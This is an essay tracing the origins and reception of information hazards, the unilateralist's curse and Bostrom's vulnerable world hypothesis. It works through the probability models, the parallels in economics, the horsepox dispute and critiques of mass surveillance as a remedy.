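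The ban is sometimes taken as an early use of Bostrom's concept. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says that Yudkowsky considered the post an information hazard. But his reply, as quoted on LessWrong, contains the phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought" and doesn't use Bostrom's term. A commenter on the original post compared it to the science fiction story "BLIT", and another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* records. Bostrom's draft had been online for at least seven months, but the people most likely to have read it took their vocabulary from science fiction.

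Roko's post wasn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because its argument was almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed this version of the argument but had worried that somebody might fix it.

One earlier writer, the literary scholar Roger Shattuck, had tried to survey the whole subject in *Forbidden Knowledge* (1996). The book runs from Adam and Eve through the Marquis de Sade to the atomic bomb and genetics, and it sorts forbidden knowledge into six categories, including dangerous or unwelcome knowledge. Bostrom cites it in his first footnote. It is the closest earlier work to Bostrom's, though Shattuck's categories are much broader and he was asking what people should be forbidden to know, a question Bostrom deliberately avoids.

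| Who | Harm to other people | Harm to the person who learns it | Harm to markets | Rules for what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists and biologists | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Economists | Yes | Yes, in bargaining | Yes | Some |
| Fiction and forums | Sometimes | Yes | No | Mostly "delete it" |
| Shattuck, 1996 | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who said it first

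Bostrom's 2009 draft is the earliest known text to use "information hazard" as a general term, though most people date the term to his 2011 paper. The EA Forum's entry *Information hazard* once gave 2009, but an editor changed it to 2011. *Information Hazards*, an entry shared by LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, has credited the 2011 paper since the entry's creation on 14 June 2012.

"Infohazard" is harder to date. Yudkowsky was using it by 2014, in a Reddit thread about the basilisk. The SCP writers may have used it earlier, but their glossaries are undated. The Alignment Forum entry did not include the short form until February 2024. The word could be an abbreviation of Bostrom's term, a separate invention, or quite possibly both.

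### What happened to the term

Biologists initially made little use of Bostrom's term "information hazard". In December 2011, within a year of his paper, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. It changed its mind a few months later. This was a clear case of an information hazard, but the board discussed it as "dual-use research of concern", a phrase it had been using since 2007.

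The term entered the field's journals largely through FHI. In 2019 Gregory Lewis and four colleagues, most of them from the institute, published "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that security rules designed for dangerous materials were badly suited to dangerous information. One of their cases was a supposedly new type of botulinum toxin. Its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence in 2013 because they thought there was no antidote, but an existing one was later found to work. Lewis and his colleagues advised scientists to consider hazards before starting the work, to ask how much a result would help good and bad actors, and to release it in the way that favours the good ones. Bostrom's paper doesn't offer this kind of practical advice, which uses hardly any of his 33 labels.

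The word "infohazard" became confusing on the forums, where many people use it only for information that harms the person who learns it, as in "BLIT". Bostrom's definition also covers information that harms other people, such as the recipe for a weapon. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* set out to clear up misconceptions about the concept. LessWrong users have proposed "cognitohazard", another SCP word, for the first kind and "exfohazard" for the second, but neither has replaced "infohazard".

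This ambiguity can cause harm. If a charity's director has been falsifying expenses, the charity's accounts are an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because publishing them would harm the director. Someone who thinks the term means "something nobody should know" might agree to keep the accounts secret.

### Broken codes in 2026

AI companies now have to make publication decisions much like Szilard's. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published two cryptographic attacks that they had found with the company's AI model Claude. One was on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

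The next findings were more serious. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also urged everyone to switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both are moving their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026) put this change in the headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

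Bostrom's modes describe this decision well. The companies held back the data but released the idea, so any rival now knows that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. They also drew attention to the subject. They could hardly avoid doing either, because nobody will replace working encryption without being told why. Withholding the dates also makes sense in these terms, because a rival who knew how quickly the discoveries came might try harder to repeat them.

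But the statement never uses the phrase "information hazard" or "infohazard". A public announcement would probably avoid the jargon anyway, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may well talk about infohazards in private. Still, the reasoning would look the same if Bostrom had never written the paper. Computer security has long had its own custom, responsible disclosure, of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, and the two companies appeal to "best practice in cryptography" and to the need to give defenders time.

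### Practice, term and typology

The practice of withholding dangerous results arose independently of FHI and Bostrom. Physicists were doing it in 1939, biologists had written guidelines by 2004, and security researchers developed their own customs.

Bostrom coined the umbrella term "information hazard", and without him it might have taken a long time to appear. Each group already had a word that suited it, and nobody was looking for one that covered viruses, insurance and spoilers together. The forums would almost certainly have had "basilisk" and probably "infohazard" too, but only for information that harms the person who knows it. Biologists would have kept saying "dual use". The loss would have been modest, and people would not have confused the narrow and broad meanings of "infohazard". A common term mainly helps people worried about AI borrow ideas from people worried about smallpox,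 and that benefit came mostly after 2015, when FHI employed both.

The typology is the most original part and the least used. It's hard to think of anyone else who would have written it, so it could have appeared decades earlier than it otherwise would have, but the benefit of each year of having it sooner is small. The distinction between data, ideas and attention is useful, but few people have needed narrower categories such as "belief-constituted value hazard".

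Bostrom could have written his paper on information hazards without FHI, since he needed only a library, a few well-read friends and an interest in classification. He might have found it harder to justify in an ordinary philosophy post, where a long list with no thesis does little for a career. The Oxford affiliation made no obvious difference to the content. The institute's clearest contribution is the 2019 paper "Information Hazards in Biotechnology", which needed biosecurity researchers and Bostrom's colleagues in the same building. "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" advised scientists on what to do about hazards they had found.

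## The unilateralist's curse

If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still publish it and so decide for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They showed that even ten careful people who all want the best for humanity will publish harmful discoveries too often.

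One of the paper's real-world examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Why more people means more mistakes

Suppose N people can each carry out some act, and it makes no difference which of them does it. The act has a true value V, which nobody knows and which is positive if the act does more good than harm. Each person estimates V with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

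If V is negative, call p the chance that one person's error is big enough to make the act look good. The act happens unless everybody refrains, so:

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person able to do a harmful act has an independent 5% chance of doing it, the act happens 40% of the time when ten people can do it and 64% when twenty can. The risk rises even though the added people are no worse at judging, because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

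The size of p depends on how bad the act is. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an act worth −1 looks good to 16% of people, so a group of four has about an even chance of someone doing it. An act worth −3 looks good to about one person in 740, so an even chance takes about 500 people. Small groups therefore mostly make mistakes about mildly harmful acts, while very large groups also make mistakes about very harmful ones.

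Good acts don't have the same problem, because everybody would have to misjudge one to stop it. But when any one person can block an act, one person's misjudgment is enough to stop a good one. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. Vetoes in the UN Security Council can work the same way, though many simply reflect national interests.

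The formula depends heavily on errors being independent. Twenty scientists who learned the subject from the same textbook may make the same mistakes. They would then behave more like three or four independent scientists, and the formula would exaggerate the danger.

### Ways to lift the curse

The paper's principle of conformity tells people in this position to act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this in several ways:

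- They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is difficult if they don't know who the others are, or if the act in question is revealing information.
- Each person can demand a higher estimate before acting. This requires no communication, only a rough idea of how many others could act.
- Each person can leave the decision to the group, by following laws and customs, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. They can still believe that the group is wrong, hence the paper's slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

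American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused gene-splicing experiments until the Asilomar conference.

The next table applies the model to four people whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The harmful act is worth −1 and the good act is worth +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful act happens | Chance that the good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on their own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
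| Everyone acts only on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| They act if at least three of the four vote for it | 1% | 88% |
| They average their estimates and act if the result is positive | 2% | 98% |

If the values of possible acts also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Averaging does best overall but needs the most communication, whereas a higher threshold prevents most of the harm without any. Even letting one person decide is a big improvement. The paper's example is the tallest person, because tall people are no more likely than others to be too optimistic.

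It isn't obvious who should vote. If only people who can carry out the act are allowed to vote, this excludes anyone who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability.

### Would rational people fall for it?

The curse depends on people trusting their own estimates too much. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that an ideally rational person wouldn't. My decision matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others probably all think the act is harmful, so I have probably missed something and should refrain too. But if everyone reasons like this, I can't infer what the others think from their inaction, and I should go back to trusting my own judgement.

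People can lessen the curse by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. Suppose that fifteen scientists each have a 75% chance of judging a paper correctly, that good and harmful papers are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the scientists all follow their own impressions, a harmful paper is published 99% of the time. If they are fully rational, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes the paper about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful paper is published falls to 43%. If they talked to each other and took a majority vote, it would fall to 2%.

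The post takes its reasoning from a 1998 paper on juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. When a conviction must be unanimous, any one juror can block it, which is the curse in reverse. FHI's researchers had also reached this conclusion early on. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in a footnote to their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, describe people who see a green light that is right 75% of the time and should act on it only sometimes. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that if identical people who can't communicate all adopt the best strategy they could share, no one person can improve the result by switching to another.

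Real people seem to be somewhere between the two extremes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theories of bidding with an experiment from 1994. When winning should have made bidders suspect they had offered too much, they bid 3.78 on average, although rational bidders would have bid about 3. In a version where ignoring what winning implies leads people to bid too little, they bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1. When winning implied nothing they could overlook, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. So the bidders went wrong by failing to consider what they could infer from winning, not simply by being too eager, and much the same mistake causes the unilateralist's curse.

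By contrast, the forum post cites a study of US government auctions in which companies bid very rationally. Companies that bid regularly can learn from their losses, but a scientist is unlikely to get much practice with discoveries that could kill millions of people.

### What about Galileo?

The most serious objection to the principle of conformity is that it would also have suppressed good dissent. The 2013 draft concedes that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. The published version omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do harm, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

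Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. They also reply that the imagined vote could include the public, who might have wanted to read the papers. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, they argue, that may be because people used to be far too deferential for other reasons, so the curse partly corrected the opposite bias. The draft included another reply, that humanity may just have been lucky. Centuries of innovation might amount to a single large bet that humanity happened to win.

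The reply about opposite biases is plausible, but it makes the case for more conformity depend on how much people conform already. The paper suggests that scientists have become less deferential since the Enlightenment and now win prizes for originality, but it doesn't measure this. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that people instinctively conform about as much as they should, in which case a conscious principle would make them conform too much.

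*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds heroes to the list, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Tubman is a poor counterexample because the model requires people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it, and she and the slaveholders didn't share one. A commenter says much the same about Galileo and the Church. Semmelweis is a better counterexample because he and his opponents all wanted their patients to live.

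Armstrong (2016) gives the most useful answer in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, which considers where the curse matters in practice. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because years of trials will follow. It is also acceptable for entrepreneurs to be too optimistic, because the market will get rid of most bad products. Caution matters most where nothing will catch the mistake later, as with very rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. This also deals with the Semmelweis case, since doctors could have stopped washing their hands if he had been wrong, whereas nobody can call back an escaped virus.

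The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" may also be harder to follow than it sounds. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models people who make the effort to form their own opinions only if they have a good enough chance of acting on them. If they must always comply, some of them will stop thinking for themselves. A vote would then count copies of the same opinion instead of the independent estimates that make voting work. This result is theoretical and doesn't test the curse, but it suggests reserving deference for a few dangerous decisions.

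### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The paper describes its idea as a moral version of the winner's curse. In 1971 three oil engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, used the winner's curse to explain why companies earned so little from offshore drilling rights. Each company estimates how much oil an area contains, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win the auction. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high. The engineers advised companies to bid less than they thought the rights were worth, especially when they had many rivals.

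The mathematics is basically the same as in an auction, since the highest of several uncertain estimates decides the outcome. But an auction winner pays for the mistake and so has a strong reason to learn from it, whereas the harm from releasing a dangerous virus falls on everyone.

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse in 2006. A person who picks the best-looking of several options tends to overestimate its value. For example, if three projects are all worth nothing and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking one will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. The remedy is to be sceptical of high estimates. The person choosing has nobody to consult or defer to, whereas in the unilateralist's curse several decision-makers consider the same option.

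### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman approached the problem through climate policy. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet quickly and cheaply, for perhaps $8 billion a year according to Weitzman (2015). The first version of that paper, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012), contrasts the usual "free rider" problem, in which countries leave others to pay for cutting emissions, with the danger of a "free driver", a country that cools the whole planet to suit itself.

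The unilateralist's curse has the same structure in one respect: any one party can act, everyone has to live with the result, and the keenest party decides. Bostrom and colleagues use the same example, with twenty countries that could each release the particles. But Weitzman's countries haven't made a mistake. Bangladesh might be right that cooling would help it, and Russia might be right that cooling would hurt it. Weitzman's "type I" and "type II" errors mean more or less cooling than a country wants, not a misjudgement of the facts.

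This difference changes which remedies work. If nineteen people disagree with you, that is evidence that you are wrong when they share your goal, but it only shows that you are outnumbered when their interests differ from yours. In the second case, a higher threshold or a frank discussion may achieve nothing. Voting can help in both cases, but Weitzman proposes a supermajority. If slightly too much cooling hurts a country three times as much as slightly too little, more cooling is worthwhile only if at least three countries want it for every one that doesn't. The rule should then require 75% of the votes.

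Weitzman seems to have worked independently. He doesn't thank Bostrom, Douglas or Sandberg, they don't cite him, and both projects date from 2012. He credits Thomas Schelling with the basic insight, in 1996, that cheap geoengineering reverses the usual climate problem. But the curse requires errors of judgement, and without them there is only a conflict. Weitzman discovered a neighbouring problem, and it's doubtful that he was about to discover the curse.

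### The economists who already had the model

Two other economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), had come much closer. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* compares a "hierarchy", where a project needs everyone's approval, with a "polyarchy", where anyone can approve it. If each of two managers has a 5% chance of approving a bad project, the hierarchy approves it 0.25% of the time and the polyarchy 9.75% of the time. Their general formula for larger organisations reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N when any one of N people can approve a project and each has probability p of doing so. They also observe that as more people are added, the chance of approval approaches certainty for any kind of project.

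In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) describe organisations whose members have the same values and differ only in their judgements. They also work out how many votes a committee should require. A simple majority is best when good and bad projects matter equally overall and members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one.

| Idea | Who decides | What goes wrong | Who bears the cost |
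|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse, 1971 | The highest of several bidders | An estimate is too high | The winner |
| Polyarchy, 1985 | Any one of several managers | Someone misjudges a project | The organisation |
| Optimizer's curse, 2006 | One person with several options | An estimate is too high | Mostly that person |
| Free driver, 2012 | The country that wants most cooling | Countries want different things | Other countries |
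| Unilateralist's curse, 2012 | Any one of several people | Someone misjudges an act | Everybody |

The central mathematical result was 27 years old when FHI's researchers started work on the curse, and they don't appear to have known it, since they don't cite Sah and Stiglitz. The two economists had not drawn the same warning from it. They wanted to know whether markets or central planning made better decisions, and polyarchy, their rough stand-in for a market, often did better because it rejected fewer good projects. They noted briefly that hierarchy might be better when one unit's projects affect others. But they were advising people who design organisations, and offered no advice to a lone scientist deciding whether to publish.

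### What the forums had by 2012

Armstrong described his 2012 report as an addendum to a paper "in preparation", and the working paper followed in 2013. The journal received the paper by Bostrom and colleagues in November 2014, accepted it in June 2015 and published it online in January 2016.

The rationalist forums had most of the ideas behind the curse by 2012. A LessWrong post explained the optimizer's curse in 2011. Robin Hanson, who wrote much of Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, had joined Tyler Cowen in arguing that people who persistently disagree are deceiving themselves about their own rationality. The curse paper cites Hanson and Cowen's work when it discusses how far people should adjust their beliefs. In the 2010 row over Roko's basilisk, one person had published something that another thought nobody should publish. A reader who knew all of this was close to the general problem,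 though none of these sources stated it.

Forum users adopted the term readily. The EA Forum entry on the curse applies it to geoengineering, Austin's rabbits and leaks about weapons. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, people also use it to argue that someone else should not do something. That argument is weak without some evidence that most informed people think the act is harmful.

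### The horsepox dispute

The best-known use of the idea outside the forums concerns the synthesis of horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. The Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues built the virus from scratch, and the journal *PLOS One* published their methods on 19 January 2018. Horsepox is harmless to humans, but smallpox killed about a billion people before its eradication in 1980. According to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the same techniques would apply directly to recreating smallpox.

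A month later, Gregory Lewis, who went on to write about information hazards in biotechnology, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) imagines that one scientist in a hundred decides to do research that everyone ought to leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists has a 1% chance of making that mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does the research.

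Others thought the work was less dangerous, or more useful, than this implies. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that making such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse the methods. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* argued that horsepox could lead to a smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects. The curse can't settle this disagreement, because the model assumes that the act is harmful. The research also wasn't a pure case of misguided altruism, since Tonix, a drug company, had paid for it.

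Identifying the problem did little to solve it. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) remarked in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### How long the wait would have been

Without FHI, the model would still have existed in economics, where few scientists or philosophers would have looked for it. It would have lacked the name, the moral advice and the application to disasters. Someone who knew about the winner's curse and worried about dangerous research could have supplied all three without much difficulty, and there were more such people every year. Biologists were arguing about bird flu experiments in 2011 and 2012, Weitzman and others were writing about geoengineering, and by 2019 AI companies were debating which models were safe to release.

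FHI therefore seems to have been about five years ahead in 2012, though it could easily have been two or ten. That makes the curse one of FHI's less secure claims to originality, even though it is the most mathematical of its ideas. Without FHI, the idea would probably have come from an economist or a LessWrong user, whose version might have covered the arithmetic and the higher threshold for acting, but not when to defer to a group one disagrees with.

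The unilateralist's curse might have been described almost as early without Bostrom, because he had two co-authors and nothing on record shows which of the three had the idea. The loss of Oxford could have mattered more. The Oxford Martin School, which helped fund the work along with the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, lists all three, including Douglas, under FHI on its page for the working paper. Bostrom and Sandberg were both Extropians and could have worked out the model anywhere, but without Oxford they would have been much less likely to write the paper with Douglas.

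## The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention gave people with bad intentions the power to destroy a city. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, which arises among people who all mean well.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

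Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to build one. He couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government believed him and banned nuclear physics, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and execute anyone caught hiding them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without electricity, while in his pessimistic version they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

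### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's precise claim is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present state of the world, which has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
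- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of an existential catastrophe, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still expect humanity to recover.

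Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few malicious people | Destruction has become easy |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Each gains by attacking first |
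| 2b | Worse global warming | Almost everyone | Each gains from a slightly harmful act |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people | They don't know about the danger |

Whether a technology creates a type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a virus that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

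In the second example, missile submarines are easy to track during the Cold War. In reality, neither superpower could find the other's submarines, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If they could have been tracked, whoever attacked first might have escaped nearly unharmed, and the fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war. In the third example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about three.

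Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into "strange matter", so a physics experiment that produced them could destroy the planet. Physicists think the chance is negligible, but they have made serious mistakes before. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

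An accident counts as type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivals. If Manhattan Project scientists had known of a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have tested it for fear that Germany would build one first, a case Bostrom would class as type 2a.

Type 0 doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Its definition, unlike the other three, doesn't refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. If people would make the same mistake even under perfect coordination, they can't rely on better government to prevent it.

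### Why the paper dwells on surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them much more closely, and governing the world more effectively. He thinks the first two can help only a little.

Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom would regard it as an existential catastrophe in itself, since humanity would stagnate forever. It makes more sense to slow down particularly dangerous work, such as developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective technology, though this would mostly just delay the danger.

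Changing people's motives would reduce the risk much only if it worked on almost everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that devastating civilisation with a new weapon could take anywhere from one to 10,000 such people, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. With 8,000 willing people, the chance of devastation is 98%, and halving their number only lowers it to 90%. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the risk by 5 or 10%.

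Ordinary selfishness is no easier to deal with. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might do something slightly harmful to save less than 1% of their income. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% instead of 1% to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

That leaves policing for type 1, global governance for type 2a and some of both for many other cases. To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a "freedom officer", who can send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose these Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would take less than 1% of the world's economic output if it cost $140 per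 person per year.

Bostrom argues that states might need to build such a surveillance system before they know of any specific threat. A blogger could explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to react, but the surveillance would take years to set up. States could build the system and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He says that the hypothesis gives one reason to want more surveillance and world government, and that he hasn't weighed it against the reasons to oppose them.

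### Six years from interview to paper

The paper came out in late 2019, but Bostrom had its central image by March 2012. In an interview with Andersen (2012) for *The Atlantic*, he described the urn, the black ball and a world where people could make nuclear weapons by "baking sand in a microwave oven". He did not mention the four types or the case for surveillance, and instead listed surveillance among the technologies that worried him.

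The working paper was online by 9 November 2018, when someone linked to it on the EA Forum, according to the forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Vox covered the paper within two weeks. A Chinese translation on Bostrom's website, *弱势世界假设* (2018), is based on version 3.15, so he had probably been revising the paper for some time.

### Who had which part

The fear that mass destruction was becoming easier was common by then. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called it "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could do terrible damage with knowledge alone. Martin Rees made much the same point in *Our Final Century* (2003), and bet that by 2020 a single case of biological terror or error would cause a million casualties. Yudkowsky joked in the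 2000s that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

The concern about weak global governance is much older. In a 1945 speech quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the hypothesis, Bertrand Russell said that "great and serious war has got to be abolished". John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that technology was advancing in a world that was "undersized and underorganized". He believed the danger came from technology's relation to geography and political organisation, so it didn't depend on anyone making a mistake. His diagnosis is close to Bostrom's, except that he was thinking about states rather than lone killers. He also thought banning dangerous technologies one by one wouldn't work, but he proposed no world government, only a series of small, correct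 decisions.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu came closest to the argument for surveillance in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that it is easier to do great harm than great good, that small groups would soon be able to kill millions, and that liberal democracies would have to give up some privacy to prevent such attacks. They also discussed climate change, where the harm comes from ordinary people's behaviour. They blamed both problems on a moral psychology that evolved for life in small communities, and wanted research into drugs or other treatments that might improve it. Bostrom cites their book only in a footnote about changing motives.

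Émile Torres had been studying who would use such weapons. The candidates included apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, people with a grudge against everyone, and moralists who think extinction would end suffering. Bostrom assumes that some such people exist but says much less about them. In a 2018 chapter that Bostrom cites, Torres argued that cheap weapons would undermine states' ability to enforce the law, and that the only plausible escape was a world government run by a friendly superintelligence.

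Carl Sagan stated most of the general hypothesis in one paragraph of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines many planets where intelligent life discovers science and quickly gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. The idea had come up earlier in discussions of why we see no aliens. In 1978 Sagan described the view that all technical civilisations destroy themselves, and called such despair premature.

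| Author | Destruction gets cheap | Remedy | General claim about technology | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1955 | For states | Small, correct decisions | Nearly | No |
| Sagan, 1994 | No | Limits on technology | Yes, briefly | No |
| Joy, 2000 | Yes | Give up some research | For three technologies | No |
| Rees, 2003 | Yes | Several partial safeguards | No | Informal (terror, error, environment) |
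| Yudkowsky, 2000s | Yes | None in the joke | As a joke | No |
| Persson and Savulescu, 2012 | Yes | Surveillance and better motives | Partly | Weapons and climate |
| Torres, 2018 | Yes | A superintelligent government | Partly | Of people, not technologies |
| Bostrom, 2018 | Yes | Surveillance and global governance | Yes | Four |

Bostrom doesn't cite von Neumann, Sagan, Joy, Rees or Yudkowsky in the paper. He knew some of their work, since he had discussed existential risk with Joy before 2002 and had edited a book with a chapter by Yudkowsky and a foreword by Rees.

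The AI researcher Paul Christiano may have published a closer precedent online in 2016. In the LessWrong discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a reader asked about his blog post "Handling destructive technology", which seemed to anticipate some of the key ideas. Bostrom thanks Christiano for comments in the published paper but doesn't cite the post.

### Objections to the panopticon

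Many readers thought the proposed remedy might do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. A commenter in the same discussion predicted that governments would immediately use such a system to enforce any norm with 51% support and to suppress all dissent. Bostrom suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties give permission. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times might keep a worse one from being built in a panic.

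Critics can draw a better argument from Bostrom's own earlier work. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, but a permanent global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. By his maxipok rule, preventing the first kind of disaster might not justify even a small risk of permanent tyranny. He could reply that some black balls would kill everyone, or that civilisation might never recover from the devastation. But then the case for surveillance depends on those worse possibilities, and meeting the 15% threshold isn't enough to justify it.

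The forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* grants that Bostrom offers only one consideration among many, but rejects even his narrower claim that mass surveillance would be necessary if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. More limited controls might greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. This wouldn't help with a weapon made from glass and batteries, but it seems a better model for biology policy than mass surveillance.

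It is also unclear how the world could get there. One commenter argued that as soon as any group began to acquire the necessary power, everyone else would feel threatened and attack it. The paper says little about this problem.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes surveillance more seriously than most critics. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he points out that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. He asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while strongly guaranteeing everyone's freedom. He thinks surveillance could be much better than it has been, since governments have usually built it with little outside oversight. But he is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's version and suspects there are other solutions.

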